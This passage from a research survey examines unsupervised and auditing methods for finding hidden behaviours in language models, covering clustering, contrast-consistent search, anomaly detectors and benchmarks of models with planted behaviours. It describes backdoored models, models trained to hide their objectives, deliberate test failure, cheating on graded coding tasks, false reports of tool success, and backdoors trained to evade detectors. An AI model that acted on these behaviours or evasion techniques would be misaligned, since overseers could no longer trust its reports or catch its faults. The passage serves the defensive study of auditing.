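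Kempf and colleagues disagree with Jiang and colleagues less than it seems, because they changed both methods and compared only two models at a time, whereas the SAE method's savings were largest with many models. On current evidence, I expect cost and the level of detail needed to matter more than accuracy when choosing between the two methods.

None of this tests crosscoders, since both methods use only responses. The closest evidence comes from models with planted behaviours. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) argue that existing crosscoders, including the dedicated kind, work poorly when fine-tuning changes the model little. Their version adds a term to the loss for the difference between the two models' activations. It found the relevant features in all ten test models, while a crosscoder with designated shared features found them in six. When they compared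 a model with an identical copy, every relative decoder norm fell between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method did not show a difference where none existed.

Even so, it only roughly matched a simpler method, the Activation Difference Lens, which looks at the average difference in activations and lets an AI agent question the model. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) outperformed that method with an even simpler one, which runs ordinary web text through both models and counts which tokens fine-tuning has made more likely. For a model trained on false facts about baking, these included "Cake", even where the text had nothing to do with food. This method needs the models' scores for possible next tokens, but not a dictionary or access to activations.

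Crosscoders take a lot of compute by comparison. Jiralerspong and Bricken needed about a day on three high-end graphics processors to collect activations, another day on one processor to train each crosscoder, and around 500,000 queries to Claude to interpret the features in each experiment. The best argument for using crosscoders anyway is that a model may represent something it rarely expresses. Kempf and colleagues think that access to internals could plausibly have revealed the assumption about the user's gender, but they did not test this.

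## Whether a dangerous behaviour must form a group

Developers might rely on unsupervised grouping as a safety check because they expect any dangerous behaviour to show up eventually as a group that someone notices. This argument has four premises:

1. The behaviour occurs in the sample.
2. It is distinct in the chosen representation, so its instances are closer to one another than to ordinary items.
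3. It has enough instances, close enough together, for the algorithm to separate them.
4. Someone who reads the group recognises the danger.

The check can catch a dangerous behaviour only if all four premises hold. If each held 80% of the time, independently of the others, the check would catch only 41% of dangerous behaviours. The premises aren't really independent, though, since a very distinct behaviour can stand out with fewer instances.

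### How large a sample has to be

Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 100,000 responses. A random sample of 10,000 responses has about a 90% chance (0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰) of containing no cases. For a 95% chance of at least one case, the sample must contain about 300,000 responses.

One case is rarely enough to form a group. If a model behaves dangerously once in every 100,000 responses, a sample of 780,000, the number of items that Gordon and colleagues clustered, would contain about eight cases on average. Their algorithm records no cluster of fewer than 20 items, so it would almost certainly miss the behaviour. A sample would need two million responses to contain 20 cases on average. If the same model answered ten million requests a day, it would behave dangerously about 100 times in that day.

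Collecting more data works well for behaviour that occurs in ordinary use, because a large developer's logs contain far more than two million responses. It helps less before release, when there are no logs. It also fails if the behaviour depends on a condition that the sample lacks, such as access to a particular tool, because more of the same prompts will still produce no examples.

### Prompts without a topic

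Giving the model almost nothing to respond to can also broaden a sample. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) wrote 36 openings with no topic, such as "Actually," and "Let's break this down." They collected 16,000 continuations from each of 16 open-weight models, 256,000 in total. They left out the chat template, the markers that normally tell a model where the user's message ends and its reply begins. With the template, models often just asked what the user wanted.

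The texts covered many subjects, and the model families differed in ways the prompts did not suggest. Just over half of the texts from OpenAI's GPT-OSS models were about programming or mathematics. Religion was the subject of 4.6% of DeepSeek's texts and less than 0.05% of GPT-OSS's. Few people would have thought to test for this difference, though it seems harmless.

The result most relevant to safety came from repetitive text, which researchers often discard. In 6.8% of the outputs, the model got stuck repeating a phrase. Kwon and Zou removed these repetitions before labelling and embedding the texts, but examined them separately. Some of Llama's repeated phrases contained links to personal social media accounts. Many of the links were invalid, but one text had working links to a Facebook account and an Instagram account. Grouping the cleaned texts would have missed these links. Leaking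 personal information is a familiar risk, so at most this is a known problem found without looking for it.

Topic-neutral prompts also have limits. The models had no tools, no task and nobody to deceive, so a behaviour such as tampering with tests could not occur. Models may also behave differently when the usual template is present. Each model contributed only 16,000 texts, so a behaviour that one model shows once in 100,000 texts has an 85% chance of being absent from that model's sample.

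### Sampling the extremes

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, deal with rarity by concentrating their sampling on increasingly extreme responses. Their method, RareTrap, works as follows:

1. Generate 1,000 prompts by turning lists of random numbers into strings of 40 tokens, and score each response for severity, for example by its length.
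2. Keep the most severe 10%, and use their lowest score as a cutoff.
3. Make small random changes to the numbers behind those prompts, accepting a change only if the new response still reaches the cutoff. Continue until there are 1,000 samples again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until enough responses reach the target severity.

Each new set represents the top tenth of the previous one, so with *m* sets, the estimated probability of reaching the target is 0.1<sup>*m*−1</sup> times the share of the last set that reaches it.

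For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, the target was a response of at least 6,000 tokens. The cutoffs rose from 492 tokens to 1,022 and then 2,243, and about 23% of the fourth set reached 6,000. The estimated probability of reaching the target is therefore 0.1³ × 0.233, or about 1 in 4,300. The estimate took 3,700 responses. The same number of random prompts would have produced fewer than one response of that length on average.

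However, RareTrap needs a measure of severity before it starts, which makes it a directed search. Eshra and colleagues used it only for overlong and repetitive responses. It also requires the behaviour to have milder versions that lead towards the severe one. Long answers lead towards very long ones, but if an agent either copies a password or doesn't, there are no milder versions to guide the search.

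The estimates also depend heavily on the prompts. Some estimates changed by up to a factor of 100 when a different language model was used to build the prompts. The researchers warn that the estimates do not show how often a behaviour occurs in real use. Still, the method collects many examples of a rare event, and grouping them could show how they differ. Among the examples they read, the researchers found models that identified that they were stuck and carried on anyway.

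### Contrast-consistent search

A behaviour with many instances in the sample can still stay hidden if the representation gives more weight to something else. The clearest evidence comes from attempts to extract knowledge from models without labelled examples. The best-known method, contrast-consistent search (CCS; Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022), looks for a direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones.

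1. Turn each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Record the model's activations for both. Standardise the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts separately, to remove most of the difference due to the answer word itself.
3. Train a probe, a small classifier that gives each text a probability of being true. Call the two probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻.

Training minimises the sum over all questions of

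[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second discourages the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0 + 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25. Training uses no labels showing which answers are correct. The hope was that few features other than truth would meet both requirements.

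In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that every yes-or-no property of the questions meets them perfectly. For example, a probe could output *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0 if a question has an even number of letters, and the reverse if it doesn't. The first term of the loss is then zero because the probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero because one of them is 0. The researchers also proved, for a slightly corrected version of the loss, that any probe can be converted into one with the same loss and arbitrary answers.

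These theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training would find them or that a probe restricted to one direction in the activations could express them. In practice, the result depends on which features are most prominent, so the researchers also ran experiments.

In one experiment, a 70-billion-parameter model read film reviews, and the task was to recover whether each review was positive. The researchers added the word "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt at random. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Instead, k-means with two clusters separated "Banana" from "Shed", as did principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction of greatest variation. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, also separated the two words perfectly.

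A more realistic version added the opinion of a character called Alice. All three methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's. The researchers acknowledge that the probe may only detect whether her word matches the proposed answer, so this doesn't prove that the model represents Alice's beliefs.

The results were weaker when Alice's view was implicit. According to the prompt, she gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes matched her answers about companies, but k-means and PCA still mostly gave the right answers.

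### How far the critique applies to clustering

The experiments with inserted words and opinions apply directly to clustering with few groups, since k-means failed in the same way as CCS. They apply less to methods that return many groups, because these methods only need the dangerous behaviour to appear somewhere among their groups, whereas CCS has to find one particular feature. In the activations with "Banana" and "Shed", positive and negative reviews were still partly separate within each word's group, so a finer partition might have recovered both distinctions.

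Finer partitions can split a behaviour across many groups, though, as k-means did with the refusals in the earlier example of a polite French sentence. If ten unrelated yes-or-no features are all more prominent than the behaviour, 1,000 instances of it could be spread over about 1,000 groups, one for each combination of features. A sparse autoencoder avoids this only if it learns a feature for the behaviour.

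Farquhar and colleagues doubt that people could list all the truth-like features and pick out the model's own knowledge, because a language model may represent the beliefs of many people and groups. This is a serious problem for finding out what a model knows, but researchers can at least test each candidate behaviour by changing the input and seeing whether the output changes.

A prominent feature may also be what a safety researcher needs to find. If a real dataset had "Banana" and "Shed" at the end of its prompts, discovering them would be useful, just as finding the source tag on the horse photographs was.

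Later work has only partly answered the critique. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of methods. On mathematics problems, a prompt in which a character agreed with one of the solutions lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed it by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. A weak distraction may therefore do little harm.

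On political statements, nearly every method followed the speaker's political leaning, even when the prompt asked about factual correctness. The exceptions combined many PCA directions, which supports looking beyond the most prominent feature. Combining directions helped on some tasks, but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues also clustered the activations and standardised each cluster separately, but this did not change their conclusions.

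*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports a related limit for a newer method, which searches for labels that a model can predict from one another. In one test, the researchers counted a poem as better if it mentioned the sun, without telling the model. The method did no better than guessing. They designed this test to be impossible, so the result is not evidence of a flaw, but it illustrates that a distinction can matter greatly to people even if the model doesn't use it to judge the same texts.

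### Different behaviour, similar activations

A behaviour can be hard to separate even when nobody adds a distraction. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned two models to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one set and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a name from another. They fitted detectors to easy questions with names from the first set, then tested whether the detectors gave higher scores to harder questions with names from the second.

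Their measure was AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen anomalous item a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For Llama 3.1 8B, the detectors averaged between 0.89 and 0.97 on five kinds of arithmetic. The detectors averaged only 0.53 on judging the sentiment of a text, even though the model had learned to behave differently on that task too.

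The results depended largely on how far apart the two kinds of prompt were in the activations. No detector did well when the difference between the two kinds' average activations accounted for less than 1% of the variance. Changing the representation sometimes helped. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the same scoring rule reached an AUROC of 0.51 with Mistral 7B's activations and 0.96 with attributions. But attributions did worse overall, and someone looking for an unknown behaviour can't use the AUROC for that behaviour to choose between activations and attributions.

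In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested failures closer to real safety concerns. They trained a safety classifier on data that excluded seven kinds of failure, then combined it with detectors for unusual conversations. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary safe conversations, the classifier alone caught 38.8% of the new failures on average, and the best combination caught 45.7%. Every method caught fewer than 20% of the cases in which a model deceived users about its use of tools or wrote insecure code.

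In a plot of the activations, ordinary safe and unsafe conversations lay roughly along a line. Extremely sycophantic replies and attempts to control the user lay along the same line, so adding a detector based on distance from ordinary data helped less with these. The classifier alone caught 83% of the controlling replies, presumably because it had learned from labelled examples which end of the line was unsafe. A grouping method has no labels to learn this from.

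Another of their detectors averaged how surprising each token was over the whole conversation. It worked poorly when only a few tokens were unusual, for example when a model falsely reported that a tool call had succeeded. Any method that represents a long transcript by an average could have the same problem.

### Anomaly detection without groups

Clustering needs several similar instances of a behaviour, but anomaly detection can flag a single item that is far from normal data. Anomaly detection is therefore the strongest option for behaviours too rare to form a dense group.

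The evidence from rare threats is mixed. Canavan and colleagues tested whether methods could distinguish malicious computer commands from safe ones. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, only a method trained on labels from an easier task had an AUROC above 0.75. On mathematics problems, however, two unsupervised methods did at least as well when every training example was wrong as when half were.

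Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) report better results in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*. They recorded each model's activation at the end of its own response and collected about 206,000 safe responses per model. The simpler of their two methods clusters the SAE features of the safe responses with k-means. It then scores a new response by its distance from the nearest cluster centre, counting only the features most often active in safe responses. The second method learns which features to use in each cluster and scores a response by how badly those features reconstruct its activation.

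They compared these methods with two simple density baselines: a mixture model fitted to the safe activations, and the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation is from the safe average, adjusted for how much safe activations vary in each direction. A probe trained on labelled harmful responses served as an upper reference point. The AUROC scores, averaged over harmful requests, hateful language and attacks designed to get past a model's safeguards, were:

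| Model | Clusters, common features | Clusters, learned features | Mahalanobis distance | Mixture model | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.762 | 0.794 | 0.756 | 0.780 | 0.982 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.914 | 0.896 | 0.892 | 0.881 | 0.993 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.937 | 0.912 | 0.913 | 0.906 | 0.972 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.915 | 0.917 | 0.914 | 0.942 | 0.993 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.900 | 0.919 | 0.843 | 0.925 | 0.990 |
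| Gemma 4 26B | 0.856 | 0.904 | 0.901 | 0.861 | 0.983 |

On the five larger models, the new methods averaged 0.904 and 0.909, against 0.893 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.903 for the mixture model. Most of the success therefore comes from the activations rather than the new clustering methods.

A probe trained with labels scored 0.982 on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, so the model's activations do separate harmful responses from safe ones. Results without labels were weak because the harmful responses are not unusual enough for such a method to find. Chen and colleagues instead take the weak results as a sign that the model's representations are poorer. Similarly, in recurrent networks, a classifier trained with labels could separate the hidden states, but k-means usually could not.

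### What the safe data assume

The detectors need no harmful examples, but people must first remove any harmful ones from the reference data. This data included the harmless parts of two of the test benchmarks and the models' correct refusals of attacks from the third, so it already contained good responses to these kinds of prompt. No one could deliberately assemble such a set for a behaviour that nobody has anticipated, and undetected cases of it might end up in the data labelled safe.

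The detectors also flag unfamiliar text as suspicious, even when it is harmless. When Chen and colleagues added two kinds of harmless text that were missing from the safe set, the AUROC of their simpler method fell to between 0.27 and 0.75. On three of the six models it was below 0.5, so the method usually ranked harmless text as more suspicious than harmful text. At a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar safe responses, it flagged between 12% and 92% of the new harmless text.

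Feng and colleagues had the same problem with ordinary conversations translated into Swahili. One of their combined detectors flagged 98.4% of them. Adding 20 Swahili examples to its reference data reduced this to 7.6% without lowering the share of real failures it caught. The fix is easy if a developer notices the problem and checks that the unfamiliar text is harmless.

Chen and colleagues corrected their scores separately for each cluster, using labels for 1% of the harmful and 1% of the unfamiliar harmless responses. The simpler method's AUROC rose to at least 0.96 on every model. The correction worked because the two kinds of response were concentrated in different clusters. Half of the harmful responses fell into two to nine of a model's 50 to 200 clusters, and half of the unfamiliar harmless ones fell into one to three others.

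That is encouraging for grouping, because someone who read a few examples from each large cluster could probably have told the two apart. However, the test set had about 314,000 harmful responses per model, all of familiar kinds, so the result doesn't show that a handful of cases would be concentrated enough for anyone to notice.

Rarity also remains a problem after detection. Suppose a detector catches 70% of dangerous responses and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, which is about the best result here for any unsupervised method before the correction. If ten of a million responses were dangerous, it would catch seven and wrongly flag about 50,000 safe ones. Grouping the flagged responses could reduce how many someone has to read, but seven might be too few to form a group.

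### Behaviour that looks routine

A person or model can see the right group and still fail to recognise the danger. A judge model labelled copying from a project's history as routine, and people often drew the wrong conclusion from a group of errors.

Some behaviours only look dangerous to someone who knows the context. Suppose a coding agent ends many tasks by saving a short note in a shared folder. Other agents read these notes, and some of the notes explain how to get round a security check. A reader who doesn't know this would probably label the group "documents its work" and move on. That could happen even if the cluster were coherent and the summary of each action were accurate.

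One reply is that readers don't need to understand the danger at first, as long as they have a reason to investigate. Zhong and colleagues say that other transcript-analysis tools are for investigators who already have a signal in mind, while Hodoscope is meant for the earlier step of finding signals to look for. A reader who learns that one model saves notes ten times as often as the others has a reason to read some of those notes. This works only when models differ, and nobody can investigate every harmless difference in depth.

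Developers could also keep old groups and reread them when someone reports a new kind of misbehaviour, to see whether it was already in their data. But this relies on somebody else discovering the behaviour first, so it doesn't help with the first case.

If a dangerous behaviour is missing from the sample, spread over many groups or labelled as routine, the researcher sees what they would see if the model were safe. Canavan and colleagues warn that unsupervised methods are most useful where nobody has correct labels, but that their failures there can go unnoticed until they cause serious harm. They recommend testing these methods on datasets that have known answers and contain the difficulties expected in real use.

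## Tests on models with planted hidden behaviours

Researchers can test a method by training a hidden behaviour into a model and checking whether the method finds it. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* describes planting an objective in a model because nobody can judge how well auditors did without knowing the model's actual objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it.

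These tests can only measure whether a method recovers behaviours that a researcher has already thought of. A method that misses most planted behaviours probably shouldn't be trusted much to find unplanted ones, but it could find every planted behaviour and still miss unplanted ones.

### AuditBench

Earlier work offered only a handful of models with planted behaviours. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56, built from Llama 3.3 70B using 14 behaviours. The behaviours include flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

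The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. One used 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other used 40,000 invented documents that describe the model as having it. The resulting models often disclosed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to, using one of two methods. The first trained the model to imitate answers that didn't reveal the behaviour, and the second also penalised disclosure. Combining the 14 behaviours with the two planting methods and the two methods of discouraging disclosure gave 56 models.

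An investigator agent, which runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, then questions a model and may use one extra tool. It finishes with ten guesses, and succeeds if a language model judges that any of them describes the planted behaviour. This is a lenient criterion, since a real auditor would have to check all ten guesses. The researchers ran the agent 16 times for each model and tool.

Three of the tools change how the agent prompts the model. The agent can write the first words of the model's answer, have the model write the user's next message, or have it continue plain text without the chat format. The overall success rates were:

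| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Any of the three prompting tools, used directly | 34.5–35.0% |
| Plain-text continuation, with varied prompts from a second model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, with varied prompts from a second model | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the answer, with varied prompts from a second model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations held by Petri | 30.9% |
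| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The prompting tools helped only when a second model wrote a diverse set of prompts, ran them all and gave the agent the results. Without this help, the agent rarely used the tools well. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, the agent never tried it.

Five tools used the model's internals: two kinds of steering, SAE features, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, and a method that reads a middle layer's activations as if they were the model's final prediction. Whether they helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

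| Behaviour planted with | Training against confession | Average change in success from internal-access tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | +6.7 points |
| Documents | Imitation and penalties | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Imitation | Less than 1 point |
| Conversations | Imitation and penalties | −3.8 points |

Even in the first row, the best prompting tools did better. Plain-text continuation with varied prompts succeeded 86.6% of the time on those models, perhaps because it resembles the documents they were trained on. In the last row, no tool of any kind raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points. A benchmark with only the first kind of model would have made most tools look much more useful than they are.

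SAEs did have one clear success in the first row. The agent identified a model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs with SAE features, compared with 1 of 16 without them. But that model was one of 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues had used while developing the tools, all of which had been trained through imitation alone not to confess. Using these models in development may have contributed to the better results on models trained this way.

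The agent also sometimes missed the behaviour when it had the right evidence. One model hardcodes answers to test cases when a programming problem is impossible. The SAE tool returned a feature for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model grows more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. The Petri summaries described this growing enthusiasm, but the agent called it sycophancy. Johnson and colleagues' participants had the same problem with slices.

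### Training a small part of the model

A behaviour may appear only in a situation that the auditor fails to think of. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, avoid having to find that situation by training the model on a few hundred blatant examples of the behaviour while updating only a random 3–25% of the trainable parameters. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form should need less training to show it everywhere.

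They measure this by training only a fraction of the model's parameters, then dividing its score for the behaviour by its score after training all of them. A model that scores 30 with 5% of the parameters trained and 60 with all of them trained gets 0.5. They then compare this ratio with the ratio for a model they believe has no hidden behaviour, or for a behaviour they believe isn't hidden. The fraction of parameters trained matters because with too few, neither model learns anything, and with too many, both learn the behaviour easily.

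For the first test, the researchers built five pairs of models. One model in each pair misbehaved, for example by ignoring an obvious danger to the user, but only when its instructions said that nobody would review its answers. The other always behaved well. Ten prompting attacks brought out the misbehaviour equally often in both models. Training 5% of the parameters distinguished the two models in all five pairs.

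The method also distinguished seven smaller AuditBench models from the ordinary Qwen3-14B they were built on. All seven had learned their behaviour from conversations and been through training that penalised confessing to it, the combination that was hardest for the investigator agent in the larger models. The examples only had to be on a topic related to the behaviour. For the model that opposes AI regulation, the examples dismissed internal safety checks and urged rapid deployment of new models. However, Kane and colleagues had picked models whose behaviour was already fairly clear, and they knew which topic to try for each.

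An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B falsely claim to have run code, a behaviour nobody had planted, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the parameters, the model scored 0.64 for false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. These scores fit the search results, though some of the gap could arise because safety training makes anger and drug advice harder to teach.

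Limited-parameter finetuning is a directed search, since each set of examples tests for one kind of behaviour. Its advantage is that the auditor doesn't need to know the trigger. Kane and colleagues have not yet measured how often it raises false alarms or misses a behaviour, or compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

### Matching one model's activations to another's

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) proposes a method that does not require the auditor to know the behaviour or its trigger, but it uses a second, publicly available model that the auditor must assume is clean.

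1. Run about 10,000 ordinary prompts through the suspect model and record its activations at the end of each prompt.
2. Train the clean model to produce the same activations on those prompts.
3. Run new prompts through both models.
4. Score each new prompt by how much the two models' activations still differ, for example by adding up 1 minus their cosine similarity over all layers.

The ordinary prompts should not contain the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect model's ordinary computation but not the hidden part. Prompts that set off the hidden part should therefore get high scores.

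In one test, the suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Trigger prompts scored 204 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. Prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter scored about 6 standard deviations above it, and prompts about an obsession with another fictional series scored about 3. An auditor who never guessed the trigger could therefore still notice unusual scores on related prompts.

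Haselhorst and colleagues tested this more widely with 518 groups of ten prompts, each group on one topic. They ranked the groups by score for each of 12 suspect models. The table gives a measure of ranking quality that equals 1 when the groups most closely related to the hidden behaviour come first.

| Hidden behaviour | Ranking quality | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Four backdoors that the researchers trained | 0.62–0.78 | 0.18–0.31 |
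| Four backdoors from other teams | 0.40–0.85 | 0.17–0.31 |
| Deliberately failing tests (Gemma-2) | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Cheating on graded coding tasks (OLMo) | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Political censorship (Qwen2.5) | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Political censorship (DeepSeek) | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The results are good for most planted behaviours but weak for censorship, the only behaviour in the table that was already present in a released model. For DeepSeek, the ranking was barely better than chance, and neither of the two relevant groups ranked in the top ten.

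OLMo's perfect score is also less impressive than it looks. Only one of the 518 groups was relevant to it, and the model's extra training had been almost entirely on graded tasks, so its activations might differ on such tasks even if it had no habit of cheating. A language model that did not know the triggers wrote most of the test groups, but the researchers specified a few that were close to them. A large collection of real prompts might not contain any groups that close to the triggers.

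The method cannot find a behaviour that occurs on ordinary prompts, such as constant flattery, because the clean model would learn to imitate it. It is also little help in finding an arbitrary trigger, such as a random password, because there are no related topics to raise suspicion. Two models from different developers may handle harmful requests differently anyway, which adds false signals.

Deliberately evading detection seems difficult, at least for the Harry Potter backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues trained versions of the suspect model to keep their activations close to the clean model's. In the strongest version, the Harry Potter group fell from 1st to 86th place, but the backdoor worked only 13% of the time.

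### Turning activations into text

The output of activation matching is a ranked list of prompts, and the auditor still has to work out what is wrong with them. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead describes an activation in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model under study. The first copy turns an activation vector *h* into a short text. The second sees only the text and produces a vector *ĥ*. Training minimises the average of

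‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

This is the same idea as an SAE, but with a paragraph of text in place of a list of feature values, and it also needs no labelled activations. The objective does not require the text to be readable, and early attempts sometimes produced gibberish, so the researchers first train both copies on summaries written by Claude. After full training, the reconstructions account for 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

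The main test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained on documents describing invented research about the biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. According to one document, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The model learned to act on 47 such biases and to hide its reason for doing so. An auditing agent succeeded if it discovered that the model had learned about these reward-model biases and was exploiting them.

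Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) succeeded 12–15% of the time without access to the model's training data. Agents without an NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the reason behind them.

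The result also depends on the setup. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models. Agents that could search the documents from the first stage of training often found the invented research almost immediately, and adding an NLA didn't help them further.

NLAs have also helped with behaviour that nobody planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA's text showed that the model had come to treat the user as a Russian speaker long before it answered. This led the researchers to search for and find training examples with a translated question and an untranslated answer. They already knew about the behaviour, but the NLA helped them find its cause, which the training data confirmed independently.

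Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the texts often contained false statements, and that these did not become rarer with training. For a prompt that was a couplet about a carrot, one text quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. Statements about the general theme were more reliable than specific details, and statements that recurred at several positions in the prompt were also more reliable. These results cover only statements about the prompt, which can be checked against it. A false statement about the model's reasoning is much harder to catch, because the copy that writes the text might infer something the activation does not contain.

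Anthropic wants such tools partly because reading a model's outputs may become less informative. Lindsey (2026) notes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that turn activations into text, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

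### How grouping might do on the same models

None of these studies ran a clustering method on its planted models, so they provide no direct comparison with grouping. AuditBench's SAE tool is the closest to grouping, and it made little difference overall. But the tool used an SAE released for the original Llama model, so the SAE could not have learned features specific to the planted behaviours. The tool also listed the strongest features on 50 general prompts without checking which features were unusual for the model.

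Haselhorst and colleagues point out that existing methods that cluster activations to find backdoors need the poisoned training data, which someone auditing a finished model usually doesn't have.

Grouping would probably struggle with some of the planted behaviours. If a model flatters every user, grouping its answers would not isolate the flattery, because every answer contains it. Comparing its answers with the original Llama's, as Hodoscope compares agents, would probably reveal the flattery. Favouritism towards Anthropic's staff is harder to find, because few prompts would mention where the user works. Kempf and colleagues' clustering baseline missed the assumption about users' gender partly for this reason.

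AuditBench's best tools suggest a way to improve the sample. When the model with the favouritism was made to write the user's messages, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models trained by imitation not to confess. Clustering many such messages could show which kinds of user a model produces unusually often, without anyone having to guess them first.

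NLA texts could be clustered too, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest. Their themes are more reliable than their details, so broad clusters might be accurate despite many of the errors. The amount of text required is a larger obstacle. Each activation needs about 500 tokens, so describing 50 activations from each of 10,000 responses would take 250 million tokens.

Running grouping methods on AuditBench would at least show how they compare with an agent that asks questions. It would be a weaker test of their ability to find behaviours nobody anticipated, because such findings earn no credit. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the quirks that Llama already had, so an agent might report a real, undocumented problem and still fail. To count such discoveries, someone would have to check the guesses marked as wrong.
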